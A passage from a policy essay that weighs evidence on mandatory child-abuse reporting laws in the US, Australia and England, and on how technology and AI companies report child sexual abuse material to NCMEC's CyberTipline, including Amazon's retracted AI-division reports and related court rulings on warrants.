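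Child Trends, a research organisation, matched federal records from 2019 with a database of state policies and similarly concluded that reporting mandates, including universal ones, did not make neglect reports more accurate. This comparison has the same weakness. It also relies on substantiation to decide which reports were accurate.

### Is an unsubstantiated report a false one?

The ratios above count every substantiated report as true and every other report as a mistake, but caseworkers can't always prove real abuse, because adults lie and the youngest children can't describe what happened. Reports handled through an alternative response also get no finding, however serious the family's problems turn out to be.

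States also change their standards of proof and definitions of neglect. New York raised its standard of proof from "some credible evidence" to "a fair preponderance of the evidence". Texas narrowed its definition of neglect to require both "blatant disregard" by the parent and either actual harm or immediate danger. Each state cites its change to explain why it now counts fewer victims.

Agencies also substantiate some false reports. NCCPR's *Latest federal data show significant decline in child abuse fatalities* (2026) argues that a substantiated report means only that a caseworker thought the allegation was slightly more likely than not to be true. NCCPR campaigns against what it considers needless removals of children, but its point about the low standard is fair. A judge may later reject the caseworker's finding.

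Several studies have tested substantiation by looking at what happened to children afterward. If it reliably separated maltreated children from the rest, children with substantiated reports should have had much worse outcomes. According to Child Welfare Monitor's summary of five of these studies, a hotline report predicts later reports and developmental problems almost as well as a substantiated report does. Jon Hussey and colleagues asked in the title of their 2005 study, one of the five, whether substantiation was a "distinction without a difference". Patricia Kohl, Melissa Jonson-Reid and Brett Drake, who used a national probability sample, called their 2009 paper "Time to Leave Substantiation Behind".

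One possible explanation is that many unsubstantiated reports concern children who really were mistreated, but there are others. Poverty or a parent's addiction can bring a family to a teacher's attention and also harm a child's development, even without abuse. After one investigation, more professionals may be watching a family, which makes another report more likely. Services may also have helped some children in substantiated cases, narrowing the gap between them and children in unsubstantiated cases. These studies are a good reason to stop calling unsubstantiated reports false, but they don't show how many are true.

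Estimates of precision could change a great deal depending on how many unsubstantiated reports involved real maltreatment. In the 2024 figures, precision was about 22% among children whose allegations investigators classified as either substantiated or unsubstantiated. If parents or other caretakers had in fact maltreated a quarter of the children in the unsubstantiated group, and every substantiated finding was right, precision would be about 41%.

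A biased measure can still show changes from year to year if the bias stays the same. If an agency confirms half of the true cases it receives both before and after a new law, a doubling of confirmed cases means that it received twice as many true ones. The assumption of constant bias is safer for Western Australia than for Pennsylvania, where the definition of abuse changed along with the duty to report. An overloaded agency may also confirm a smaller share of true cases because its caseworkers have less time for each, and a before-and-after comparison would then understate how many true cases the law brought in.

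Mathews has argued for looking at whether a report leads to help or shows that a child needs it. The 2016 Western Australian study had no data on this. In the federal data for 2023, agencies provided services after an investigation or assessment to 300,288 victims and 586,986 children whom they had not found to be victims. About two-thirds of the children who received services therefore had no substantiated report, which supports the view that a report can be useful without a finding of abuse. However, the same data include 40,076 children without a finding who went into foster care, and it would be hard to justify counting all of those cases as successes.

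### What defenders and critics make of the numbers

Mathews (2014) argues in *Mandatory Reporting Laws and Identification of Child Abuse and Neglect* that the debate wrongly treats all maltreatment alike. Reporting patterns differ by type of abuse and group of reporters, so a duty that makes sense for one may not for another. In Australia, sexual abuse made up only about 10–12% of all reports over ten years. A mandate limited to sexual abuse can therefore find hidden victims without generating many reports about dirty clothes or missed meals.

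Sexual abuse is also very well hidden. A review of earlier studies found that 60–70% of adult survivors had told nobody as children. Australian surveys suggest that about 14% of girls and 5% of boys suffer sexual abuse before they turn 16, while agencies substantiate about 112 cases per 100,000 children a year. Even if every case involved a different child, that would add up to about 1.8% of children over 16 years, less than a fifth of the share the surveys imply. Surveys and agencies define abuse differently, so the fraction is rough, but sensitivity this low is a strong argument for accepting more mistaken reports.

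Mathews also compared two similar jurisdictions, only one of which required professionals to report sexual abuse. That jurisdiction received twice as many reports and identified 4.73 times as many sexually abused children. This is the most impressive result cited by defenders of mandates, but it probably overstates the effect of the duty. People without any duty made about 47% of the reports there, which is roughly as many as everyone made in the other jurisdiction. Yet their reports led to more than twice as many confirmed cases as all the reports in the other jurisdiction. A legal duty on professionals can't easily explain that difference. The two agencies probably differed in how they investigated or what they counted as confirmed.

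The critics' strongest argument is that investigations can harm the families in the other ten or fourteen reports. Experts whom ProPublica consulted say an investigation can be traumatic even if it finds nothing. Researchers estimate that more than half of Black children in the United States will be the subject of a child protection investigation before they turn 18, nearly double the rate for white children.

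Fear of a report may also keep parents from asking for help. Kelley Fong, a sociologist at the University of California, Irvine, interviewed dozens of poor mothers in Rhode Island and Connecticut, some of whom avoided public assistance because they feared being reported. April Lee, a mother in Philadelphia, told a doctor she was struggling after a rape. She believes someone at the clinic then called the child abuse hotline. The city took her three children, and she did not regain custody for years.

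If parents stay away from clinics and schools, professionals see fewer abused children. A mandate could then lower the share of abused children who are reported while raising the number of reports, and the agency's records wouldn't show the drop. Nobody has measured the size of this effect.

Richard Wexler, NCCPR's executive director, adds that abolishing the duty wouldn't end reporting, because professionals could still call when they thought it right. Teachers and police officers in Western Australia did file hundreds of reports a year before the law required them to. But the number of confirmed cases doubled after the law required reporting, so professional judgment alone had evidently left many children unreported.

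### Are children safer?

Finding a maltreated child helps only if someone then does something useful. According to Child Welfare Monitor, in 2024 agencies provided services to 296,738 of the 532,228 children they found to be victims. The other 44% had no recorded services.

Judging by deaths, the most obvious measure of safety, children in Pennsylvania seem to have become less safe. The number who died or nearly died from confirmed abuse rose from 96 in 2014 to 194 in 2021, according to ProPublica. Rachel Berger, a pediatrician who served on the task force behind the reforms, told legislators in 2020 that the changes "may have inadvertently made children less safe" by drawing resources away from real cases.

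The death figures can't establish whether the reforms made children safer. NBC Philadelphia reported that the state attributed an early part of the rise, to 127 deaths and near-deaths in 2016, partly to the revised child protection law. Jon Rubin, the state official responsible for the hotline, also pointed to the fentanyl epidemic, which began to strain the system in 2017. He said the reforms' effect on children's safety is "really hard to evaluate." Todd Stephens, a legislator who helped write the reforms, believes they worked, citing the 6,000 additional children confirmed as abuse victims. That increase is evidence that the agencies found more cases, but it doesn't show what happened to those children afterward.

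National death counts are also hard to use. NCCPR reports that known child abuse deaths fell by 12% between 2022 and 2024. Child Welfare Monitor responds that in the latest year, the combined drop in five states was larger than the national drop, and that all five have acknowledged changes or errors in how they counted. NCCPR also cites a study of 3.4 million case records and more than 20,000 deaths, which found no link between the use of foster care and child abuse deaths. That study concerns what agencies do after a report, so it bears only indirectly on whether the law should require reporting.

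A better test would measure harm without relying on the agencies that receive the reports. It could use hospital records of serious injuries. It could also ask young adults about their childhoods, as prevalence surveys already do, and compare those who grew up before a mandate with those who grew up under it.

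## Why professionals report weak cases and miss serious ones

An agency's records of a family usually begin when a teacher, police officer or doctor decides to call. As a group, these professionals report many families over little more than dirty clothes but fail to report some children in serious danger. Carelessness explains some of this, but conscientious people would make both mistakes too, because the law doesn't tell them how suspicious they have to be before they report.

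### How likely is a "reasonable suspicion"?

Most state laws require a report when a professional has a "reasonable suspicion" of abuse, or something close to it. Levi and Brown (2005), in *Reasonable suspicion*, asked 1,249 Pennsylvania pediatricians to imagine examining a child with an injury that abuse might have caused, and to say how likely abuse would have to be before they had a reasonable suspicion.

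| Probability of abuse required | Share of pediatricians |
|---|---|
| 10–35% | 35% |
| 40–50% | 25% |
| 60–70% | 25% |
| 75% or more | 15% |

Suppose these doctors all examine the same child and agree that abuse is 50% likely. If they follow their own answers, about 60% of them will report the family. If they agreed that abuse was 70% likely, about 15% still wouldn't report, while some of their colleagues would report a child with a 10% chance of abuse. The agency therefore receives weak cases from some doctors but not the stronger cases that others see, even though all of them think they are obeying the law.

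Doctors still in training gave much the same answers as experienced ones, and doctors who considered themselves expert in child abuse agreed with each other no more than the rest did. *Child Abuse Experts Show Wide Variability in Setting the Threshold for Reporting* (Levi and Whitehead, 2008) found similar disagreement among members of an international honor society for child abuse specialists.

Levi and Brown also asked how high abuse would have to rank on a doctor's list of possible explanations for the injury. Nearly half the doctors said it could rank fifth or lower. If only one explanation can be right, abuse in fourth place is at most 25% likely, because the three explanations above it are each at least as likely. Yet many doctors accepted fourth or fifth place and also said they required a probability of 50% or 60%. In all, 85% gave inconsistent answers to the two questions. Many of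 them probably had no fixed threshold in mind, so the table is only a rough guide to what they would do with a real child.

Doctors in Germany, where the law generally permits reports of suspected child abuse but doesn't require them, seem to want more certainty than American doctors. In the *Survey on Reporting of Child Abuse by Pediatricians*, 63% of German respondents said maltreatment had to be among the top three explanations, compared with 48% of Americans. The largest group of Germans, 21%, required a probability of at least 80%. The difference is consistent with a legal duty lowering the threshold, but German and American doctors differ in many other ways.

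When reporters disagree about how much suspicion warrants a report, a clearer trigger could bring their thresholds closer together, reducing both weak reports and missed cases. A heavier penalty instead lowers everyone's threshold, including that of doctors who already report at a 10% probability of abuse. In Relias Media's *'Reasonable suspicion' in suspected child abuse cases*, Levi said that putting a probability in the law would improve agreement but not make it perfect. That seems right, since two doctors can still estimate different probabilities from the same bruise.

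An AI company can give all its reviewers the same threshold, so its staff should disagree less than doctors do. Different companies could still choose very different thresholds.

### Why weak cases get reported

Professionals often learn in training to report when in doubt. ATrainCEU's *Pennsylvania*, an online course for that state's professionals, includes the advice that "it is better to err on the side of making a report", to protect children and to avoid liability. This is sound advice for an individual reporter, because there are penalties for failing to report and immunity for reports made in good faith.

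Employers add to the pressure to report weak cases. *Understanding Overreporting in Public Schools* (Downs and Barbee, 2025) reports a survey of teachers in Louisville, Kentucky. More than two-thirds had at some point felt obliged to make a report when they were unsure or thought it unwarranted. About half cited state law as a reason, 36% cited school policy, and 27% cited a supervisor or another school employee.

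However, only 68 teachers answered, all volunteers recruited by an advocacy group through a union newsletter and the group's own contacts. Teachers who feel obliged to report also may not actually do so. The survey is decent evidence that the pressure exists, but it can't show how common that pressure is across the district.

The figures for the surrounding county are firmer. Educators made nearly a quarter of the 19,372 reports there in the 2024 fiscal year. The agency accepted 4,788 of the reports and substantiated 15% of those, so fewer than 4% of all reports led to a finding of maltreatment.

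Some weak reports are requests for help. In its *Final Report* (2025), Colorado's Mandatory Reporting Task Force found that some professionals who don't suspect abuse call the hotline to get a family food or housing, because they have nowhere else to call. In a survey of 1,127 educators reported in AFT's *Nobody Wins* (2025), 64% of respondents said they had expected the child welfare agency to connect the family with social services after their latest report, and 17% had expected it to remove a child. AFT, a teachers' union that wants to replace mandatory reporting with support for families, acknowledges that its sample isn't representative.

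Poverty is also easier to see than most abuse. A teacher sees a child's dirty clothes every day, but a child who is being sexually abused may look well. When AFT asked what had prompted the latest report, about 29% of the comments mentioned signs that the union associates with poverty, such as poor hygiene, missed school and hunger. About 35% mentioned suspected physical abuse, so teachers were not reporting poverty alone.

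### Why serious cases go unreported

Colorado set up its task force because of a case at Children's Hospital Colorado. Employees there suspected that the mother of Olivia Gant, a seven-year-old patient, was medically abusing her, but nobody told outside authorities until after Olivia died in 2017, according to Colorado Politics (2025).

Many professionals have at some time suspected abuse and not reported it. *The Role of Professional Background, Case Characteristics, and Protective Agency Response* (Zellman and Bell, 1990) reports a 1987 survey of 1,196 doctors, psychologists, social workers, school principals and heads of child care centres in 15 states.

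| Behaviour over the respondent's career | Share |
|---|---|
| Had reported and never withheld a report | 44% |
| Had sometimes reported and sometimes withheld | 33% |
| Had neither reported nor withheld | 17% |
| Had withheld and never reported | 6% |

Almost 40% had therefore withheld a report that the law required. The true share may be higher, since respondents were admitting to breaking the law. The survey doesn't show what proportion of their suspected cases they left unreported, and attitudes may have changed a good deal since 1987.

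Professionals who didn't report a suspicion most often held back because they lacked enough evidence, although the law requires only suspicion. Others thought the situation had resolved itself, that a report would disrupt the child's treatment, or that they could do more for the family themselves. Professionals who believed that reports often harm children were the most likely to report only some of their suspicions.

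Zellman and Bell also gave their respondents short fictional cases with varying details. Respondents were more inclined to report if the abuse was severe or the family had a history of abuse, and much less inclined to report if the child withdrew the accusation when questioned. Treating a withdrawal as a reason not to report is dangerous, because abused children sometimes withdraw true accusations under pressure from their families.

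The researchers then visited child protection agencies in six states and found that too many reports could discourage further reporting. Nearly all the agencies had responded to a lack of staff by accepting only more severe cases. People reporting abuse often waited a long time on the telephone, and those who regularly dealt with an agency learned that it did nothing about moderate abuse. Some of them may then have stopped calling. Weak reports from some professionals can therefore discourage others from reporting stronger cases.

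Zellman and Bell suggested that such discretion might be an appropriate response by knowledgeable reporters when agencies can't handle every case. A psychologist who withholds a report that the agency would have rejected saves everyone some time. But nobody checks the psychologist's judgment, and a teacher and a neighbour may each have noticed something else about the same child. The agency can combine these observations only if people report them.

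Later research describes similar frustrations. Jill McTavish and colleagues reviewed about 40 qualitative studies in *Mandated reporters' experiences with reporting child maltreatment* (2017). Reporters described bad experiences much more often than good ones, including poor responses from agencies and little information about what had happened to the child. Such studies explain why people hesitate to report, but they can't show how many do. In *Factors that Influence Child Abuse Reporting* (2015), Walsh and Jones present a survey answered by 556 professionals. 61% thought the reporting process needed improvement, and many of them wanted better screening and an easier way to report.

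The broadest measure of missed cases is the *Fourth National Incidence Study of Child Abuse and Neglect* (2010), which Andrea Sedlak and colleagues carried out for the federal government. In 2005 and 2006 they asked professionals in schools, hospitals, police departments and other organisations in 122 counties to describe the maltreated children they encountered. The researchers decided which cases met the study's definitions, then compared them with those that child protection agencies had investigated.

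An estimated 1.26 million American children a year suffered demonstrable harm from maltreatment. Child protection agencies investigated only 32% of these cases, leaving about 850,000 uninvestigated. Under a looser definition that included children in danger of harm, agencies investigated 43% of some 2.9 million cases.

Professionals may have reported some of the others to an agency that screened the reports out. The estimates also rely on professionals' descriptions, some of which an investigation might have disproved. But they cover only children whose maltreatment somebody had noticed, and the gap would be larger if they included children whose abuse nobody had noticed.

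### What reports do to families

According to Colorado's task force, Black children appear in the state's hotline reports at 1.27 times their share of the population, and white children at 0.64 times theirs. Bias could produce this pattern, but so could differences in poverty and actual maltreatment. The figures on investigations that end without a finding don't measure whether reporters treat similar families differently.

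*Reframing Child Protection in Emergency Medicine* describes research by Lane and colleagues on children with fractures. Black and Latino children were eight times as likely as white children to receive a full set of X-rays to look for hidden injuries, and four times as likely to be reported. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for insurance status and the likelihood that the injury was abusive.

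Hymel and colleagues studied children with head injuries in intensive care at 18 sites. Doctors were twice as likely to evaluate and report minority patients for abuse, and the disparity was largest among patients who seemed to be at low risk. Such bias can cause both errors, because doctors investigate some Black families needlessly and may overlook abuse in white children they don't X-ray. These studies are observational and may have missed some differences between the patients, but they are much stronger evidence than comparisons of each group's share of reports with its share of the population.

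In Zellman and Bell's experiment with fictional cases, professionals were more inclined to report poorer families, although income mattered less than the severity of the abuse or the family's history.

A report can also damage the relationship that allowed a professional to notice a problem. In the AFT survey, 28.5% of educators said that the child's or family's relationship with the school had worsened after a report, which AFT emphasises, but 24.8% said it had improved and 34.4% had seen no change. In Louisville, 19% of the teachers had noticed a change in their relationship with a parent, and 10% said that a change had made it harder to help the family later.

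The evidence that families avoid help comes mostly from interviews, such as Kelley Fong's with poor mothers in Rhode Island and Connecticut. Colorado's task force also concluded, after hearing from families and professionals, that fear of a report often keeps families away from doctors, teachers and advocates. These accounts show that avoidance happens, but not how common it is. Comparing clinic attendance before and after a change in the law would be a more direct test.

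### American attempts to improve reports

Colorado has changed several parts of its duty to report, and most of the changes took effect on September 1, 2025. The state's child protection ombudsman lists them in *Changes to Colorado's Mandatory Reporting Laws*. Professionals may no longer report a family because of its race, poverty or disability, and the duty now covers only what they encounter in their work. They have up to 24 hours to report. A professional who calls about an incident that the hotline already knows about can take a reference number instead of making a full report.

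Colorado's reference numbers should reduce duplicate reports without losing information. But the state also dropped the written report that used to follow each telephone call, which makes reporting easier and could encourage weak reports. The effect of the rule on poverty will depend on how well teachers can tell a parent who can't afford food from one who is withholding it.

No results from the Colorado law are available yet. The task force considered recommending a study of how well mandatory reporting works but decided it already had enough information. That was a missed opportunity, because the state could have measured reports and confirmed cases before and after the changes.

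New York State and Los Angeles County have tried to change reporters' habits with an approach their agencies call "mandated supporting". A teacher worried about a family's empty refrigerator, for example, is meant to consider first whether the family needs food instead of an investigation. Several states also run "warmlines", telephone services that direct families to help when no child is in immediate danger. Downs and Barbee call the warmlines promising, but there is no good evidence yet that these approaches reduce weak reports without also reducing serious ones.

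Texas has targeted a different source of weak reports, anonymous callers. Since September 2023 its hotline has required callers to give their names, which the agency keeps confidential. This should discourage malicious callers, but it may also deter relatives who fear retaliation. It will do little to reduce defensive reporting by professionals, who generally have to identify themselves anyway. Its effect on abused children is also unmeasured.

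### England's narrower duty

England chose a much narrower trigger for its new reporting duty. Under the Crime and Policing Act 2026, people who work or volunteer with children must report sexual abuse if they witness it, or if a child or perpetrator tells them about it. They don't have to report abuse they only infer from a child's behaviour. The independent inquiry that recommended the duty wanted it to also cover observed signs of abuse. The Home Office's *Mandatory Reporting Duty for Child Sexual Abuse* (2025) explains that the government limited the trigger to keep out large numbers of "vague or marginal suspicions".

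This should make the reports more precise but leave considerably more cases unreported. The Home Office cites survey evidence that only 24% of adults who had experienced rape or attempted rape before age 16 told anyone at the time. Some of that 24% must have told a friend or relative, who has no duty to report. Unless a professional witnesses the abuse or the perpetrator confesses, the new duty can't reach most of these children.

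The Home Office used scenarios of 770 to 2,300 extra referrals to social services. Western Australia's first mandate brought in about 1,570 extra reports a year, from roughly one twenty-fifth of England's population. England's narrow trigger for reporting probably accounts for part of the difference, and its professionals already follow official guidance to report suspected abuse.

The penalties are also unusual. Staying silent isn't a crime, although people can lose the right to work with children for it. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) explains that criminal penalties might frighten volunteers away. But the inquiry had found that institutions often put their reputations ahead of children's safety, so anyone who tries to stop somebody else from making a required report faces up to seven years in prison. An AI engineer who wants to disclose a failure may face similar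 pressure from an employer.

The duty is not yet in force. The act became law on April 29, 2026, according to *Mandatory reporting of child sexual abuse* (2026), a notice from the children's charity NSPCC. In June, the Home Office minister Sarah Jones told Parliament that the duty would begin no earlier than 12 months after the act became law (*Offences against Children*, 2026).

Even this narrow duty leaves some doubt about who must report. Premier Christian News reported in August that the duty wouldn't cover what priests hear in confession, because hearing confession isn't a regulated activity (*New law says clergy 'not legally bound to report' disclosures of abuse*). A Home Office spokesman said there were no religious exemptions for people who work with children.

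The government plans to review the law five years after it takes effect. But the Home Office thinks it may be impossible to tell whether the duty to report caused any later changes, and police forces don't routinely record how a case reached them. Unless they start doing so, it may never be clear how many abused children in England the law helped to identify.

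## The CyberTipline: what companies send and what investigators can use

England's new duty applies to people who work with children and may hear about abuse directly. The United States also requires reports from technology companies, which often learn of a crime only because software has flagged a user's file. Their reports go to the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a private nonprofit, has run since 1998. The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, more than four times the number of suspicious activity reports that American financial firms filed. Several AI developers already report users to it, so it is the closest precedent for a duty to report dangerous users.

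### From a match to a police unit

Suppose a man uploads an abuse image to a cloud storage service. The service's software computes a hash of the file, a short code that works like a fingerprint, and compares it with the hashes of known child sexual abuse material (CSAM). NCMEC supplies a list of more than 12.1 million such hashes, which 78 companies were voluntarily using by the end of 2025, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*. NCMEC's analysts review an image or video at least three times before they add its hash to the list.

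If the hash matches, the company files a report, often without any employee looking at the image. NCMEC's software then recognises files that analysts have already labelled. About half the images and nearly three-quarters of the videos that companies sent in 2025 were duplicates, so this saves analysts a great deal of work. They concentrate on the new files and label them with details such as the child's estimated age and any signs of violence.

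NCMEC also tries to work out where the offence happened. The most useful clue is often an IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. If the upload came from an American state, the report goes to one of the Internet Crimes Against Children task forces, police units that specialise in these cases. About 9% of the reports in 2025, some two million, concerned the United States, while 77% concerned other countries and 14% had no known location.

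The task force then usually needs a subpoena or a warrant to find out who used the account. If the report doesn't explain why the company suspected a crime, the investigation may end there.

In 2025, NCMEC marked only about one in 400 reports, or more than 53,000, as urgent or involving a child in imminent danger. An investigator who handled reports in the order they arrived would reach most of those children late.

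### What the law makes companies send

Under 18 U.S.C. 2258A (*Reporting requirements of providers*), an online service must report "as soon as reasonably possible" once it has "actual knowledge" of facts that show certain kinds of apparent crime. This trigger is much narrower than the "reasonable suspicion" standard in most child abuse laws. Section 2258A doesn't require companies to search for such facts. They may, but don't have to, report a crime that someone seems to be planning.

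The law requires so little information that a company can comply by sending a report nobody can investigate. The company must provide its postal address, telephone number, fax number and email address, name a contact person, and report the facts or circumstances it knows about. It has "sole discretion" over whether to include the user's identity, IP address and location, the time of the upload or the image itself.

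In May 2024, the REPORT Act (*Revising Existing Procedures on Reporting via Technology Act*, 2024) required companies to report two more crimes, the sex trafficking of children and the online enticement of children into sexual acts. It also required companies to preserve the contents of a report for a year instead of 90 days, which gives investigators in slow cases more time to obtain them. The Act sharply raised the maximum fines, according to the amendment notes to the U.S. Code.

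| Knowing and willful failure to report | Before May 2024 | Now, under 100 million monthly users | Now, 100 million or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| First failure | $150,000 | $600,000 | $850,000 |
| Later failures | $300,000 | $850,000 | $1,000,000 |

In terms of the earlier filing model, Congress raised the penalty $F$ for not reporting but let companies keep the filing cost $c$ low by including almost no information, which favours many thin reports. The STOP CSAM Act, a bill that NCMEC supports, would require companies to include more. In *Testimony of Staca Shehan* (2026), an NCMEC vice president told a Senate subcommittee in March that better information about victims' identities and locations would help police reach them sooner.

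### Why the number of reports doesn't measure crime

The CyberTipline received 36.2 million reports in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024, a fall of 43%. More than half of the drop came from a change in how Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, filed its reports. In March 2024, Meta began to "bundle" them, so that one report could cover thousands of people who shared the same viral image. A bundled report still lists every user and incident.

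In *Testimony of Yiota Souras* (2025), NCMEC's chief legal officer counted bundled incidents separately and found 29.2 million incidents for 2024. Bundling therefore accounts for 8.7 million of the missing reports, and the remaining 7 million are incidents that companies would have reported in 2023 but didn't in 2024.

Facebook alone reported about 6.9 million fewer incidents. Souras thought the most likely cause was the end-to-end encryption Meta had introduced in Facebook Messenger, which prevents the company from seeing what users send. Google, X, Discord, Microsoft and Synchronoss each reported at least 20% less than the year before, for reasons NCMEC couldn't explain. If Facebook's fall was nearly as large as the total fall, increases at other companies must have roughly offset those declines.

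Much larger changes also underlie the small rise to 21.3 million in 2025. The figures below are estimates based on NCMEC's and Amazon's published totals.

| Source of change, 2024 to 2025 | Reports |
|---|---|
| Amazon's AI division | about +1.07 million |
| Online enticement | about +0.85 million |
| Child sex trafficking | about +0.08 million |
| Everything else | about −1.15 million |
| Total | about +0.85 million |

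Amazon later admitted that almost all of its AI division's reports were mistakes. Without those mistakes, the total would have fallen slightly. "Everything else" may have declined partly because bundling and the new encryption were in place for all of 2025 but only part of 2024.

The law's clearest effect is on trafficking reports. Companies filed 8,480 in 2023, when these reports were voluntary, and 105,877 in 2025. Trafficking can't plausibly have grown twelvefold in two years, so Shehan is probably right that the new duty exposed cases that companies previously didn't report. But unlike Western Australia's child protection agency, NCMEC gives no count of confirmed cases, so we don't know how many new victims the extra reports include.

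The law's effect on enticement reports is harder to separate from an earlier trend. These reports grew from 44,000 in 2021 to 186,000 in 2023, before the reporting duty existed, and then to 546,000 in 2024 and 1.4 million in 2025. Financial sextortion, in which a criminal threatens to publish a teenager's nude pictures unless the teenager pays, was also becoming more common in the reports.

A few companies can noticeably raise or lower the national total by themselves. More than 2,000 companies are registered with the CyberTipline, but only about 300 filed any reports in 2025. Five of them sent more than three-quarters of the reports, and Meta alone sent about half.

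### What was in the 1.5 million AI reports?

NCMEC began counting reports linked to generative AI in 2023. It recorded 4,700 that year, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025, according to an early version of its page *Generative AI (GAI)*. Many people read these numbers as a sharp rise in AI-made abuse images.

In July 2025 the *New York Times* reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in half a year, 380,000 of them from Amazon, under a headline about AI-generated abuse images flooding the internet. The press release for a Senate bill repeated the claim. Riana Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* traces the misunderstanding to the CyberTipline's form, which has a single checkbox labelled "Generative AI". Companies tick it for a newly generated image, but also for a text request or for an existing image that a user uploads to a chatbot or that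 is in a model's training data.

All of Amazon's reports were of the last kind. The company had been scanning public web material before training models on it, and none of its reports concerned AI-generated images. Bloomberg revealed this in January 2026, half a year after the first alarming figures. Amazon also told Bloomberg that it had deliberately set its software to flag too much, to avoid missing anything.

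In April, Amazon (2026) told Senator Charles Grassley, in response to his questions, that its AI division had filed 1,098,047 reports in 2025. Employees later looked at the files and confirmed 4,376 as CSAM, about 0.4% of the total. The company retracted the other 1,093,671 reports.

This is the closest case in the record to the crying-wolf model. Filing took Amazon almost no effort, because software did it and the reports contained so little. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that the reports included neither the file nor its hash, and that NCMEC had learned of the false positives only a week before the Bloomberg story. The police could not use even the 4,376 real images until Amazon supplied web addresses for those it could trace.

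NCMEC has since revised *Generative AI (GAI)*. The later version gives "more than 400,000" reports for 2025 and no longer mentions Amazon, presumably because of the retraction. It divides the reports as follows.

| What the report describes | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| CSAM in training data | over 12,000 |
| A user generating or possessing AI-made CSAM | over 7,000 |
| A user uploading a file and trying to make CSAM with a text prompt | over 30,000 |
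| A user applying AI to a CSAM file without a text prompt | over 145,000 |
| Other uses, such as sexual chats | over 3,000 |
| Unclear | over 200,000 |

Half of the remaining reports still don't show what AI had to do with the case. The earlier version listed 133,000 reports as unclear, which left about 70,000 in no category.

In its annual report, NCMEC combines three of these rows to count more than 182,000 reports that involved offenders "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" AI-made CSAM. Most of these, 145,000, were about users who applied AI to an existing file. Only about 7,000 reports clearly describe a user who had made or kept an AI-generated image.

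The count of AI reports can also be too low. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC staff identified more than 158,000 images and videos in reports as AI-generated, while the companies that sent files had labelled only about 11,000 that way. A report without the AI label may contain several AI-generated images, even though a large number of reports with the label may contain none. In June 2026, Senator Ossoff's office (2026) was still asking NCMEC which companies' reports made up the AI total and what they contained.

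Even the growth since 2024 is uncertain. The revised figures imply a sixfold increase, from 67,000 to 400,000, but the 2024 total includes 30,759 reports from Amazon's AI division. If the division ticked the same box that year, nearly half of the 2024 total was probably unreliable too, and reports from other companies rose about elevenfold.

OpenAI's figures have also risen steeply. Briefly's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* (2025) gives those for early 2024, and OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives the latest.

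| January to June | Reports to the CyberTipline | Pieces of content |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 947 | 3,252 |
| 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 |
| 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 |

OpenAI cautions that it may file several reports about one user or one image, for instance when the image appears in different accounts. Its total also includes the supplements it sends when it learns more about a serious case. The number of offenders is therefore unknown, though it must be smaller than the number of reports unless many reports name several people.

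Part of the growth from 2024 to 2025 came from splitting content into more reports. Reports increased 79-fold but pieces of content only 23-fold, because the average report shrank from more than three pieces to about one. Both numbers have since risen 69%, so splitting doesn't explain the later growth, which could reflect more users, better detection or more crime. A report may concern someone who uploaded an old abuse image to ChatGPT or someone who asked it for a new one.

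### Why police struggled to rank reports

For the best-known study of the CyberTipline, published in April 2024, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory interviewed people at technology companies, at NCMEC and in law enforcement. Officers said they had too many reports, but the harder problem was deciding which to investigate first. For example, two reports might each describe a man who had uploaded one known image. One man might have done nothing else while the other was abusing a child at home, and an officer could not tell from the reports which was which.

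Weak reports made this worse. NCMEC classed only 49% of the reports in 2022 as actionable. The others either lacked information police needed or concerned viral images that many people had already reported. A report with no location is useless whatever the crime. Viral images often come from people who share them in outrage and pose no danger to children. The researchers also found that NCMEC had been slow to adopt technology that could help police sort reports.

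Some of this has improved. In 2025 NCMEC passed on 18.8 million reports as "referrals", meaning they had enough information to act on, and classed 4.5 million as "informational". These add up to 2 million more than the reports it received, so the exact share that were referrals is uncertain, but it was probably around 80% to 90%.

That looks like a large gain over 49%, though bundling must explain much of it. Viral images used to generate millions of reports in the weaker category, and Meta now combines those reports. Location data is a simpler test, and it hasn't improved. Grassley (2026) noted that about 10% of the reports in 2024 had too little information for NCMEC to tell where the crime happened, and in 2025 the share among companies' reports was more than 10%.

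NCMEC also named 12 companies that gave no usable location in more than half of their reports. Four of them make AI products: Amazon's AI division, Character Technologies, Invoke AI and xAI. New companies may take time to learn what the police need. Incidents involving chatbots and image generators can also be hard to fit into a form that NCMEC designed for files passing between people.

The tools have changed more slowly than the volume. Until early 2026, police who wanted NCMEC's help to identify children in seized images had to copy the files onto a drive and mail the drive. An electronic system opened on January 29, and officers used it more than 820 times in about a month. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that a redesign of the reporting system itself was at an early stage and would take several years. As of January, the reporting form had no specific field for a hash match's identifier, which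 would help investigators check why a company had flagged a file.

### Files that no employee has viewed

The police may not be able to open a reported file straight away. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution generally requires the government to get a warrant before it searches somebody's private files. It doesn't restrict private companies, and the police may repeat a search that a company has already made, but they may need a warrant if only software has examined the file.

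In United States v. Wilson (2021), Google's software matched four images that a user had attached to emails. No Google employee looked at them, and NCMEC forwarded them unopened. An investigator in San Diego opened them without a warrant, then described them to a judge to get warrants for the user's account and home. The federal appeals court for the western states ruled that the investigator had needed a warrant to open the images, because viewing them revealed more than Google had known, and it overturned the conviction.

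A different appeals court had reached the opposite result a year earlier, in United States v. Miller. It accepted that a company with a reliable hash match knows practically everything an officer would learn by looking at the file. That depends on how strictly the company sets its software to match files. Google's matches were presumably strict, but Amazon's were wrong 99.6% of the time, and a report doesn't necessarily show how strict the matching was.

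If an employee views the file before the company reports it, the police can view it too without a warrant. Human review also catches false positives, but the company has to pay people to look at abuse images all day. An automated report costs the company less but makes more work for the task force, which may have to apply for a warrant just to find out whether the report is worth pursuing. The Stanford researchers found that some companies created this problem by accident because they didn't indicate on the form that somebody had viewed the file.

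The same reasoning could apply to chatbot conversations. If software flags a threatening conversation and forwards it unread, a court that follows Wilson might require a warrant before an officer reads it. Officers can sometimes act without a warrant in an emergency, but they would need some reason to think the emergency was real.

### The complaints of 2026

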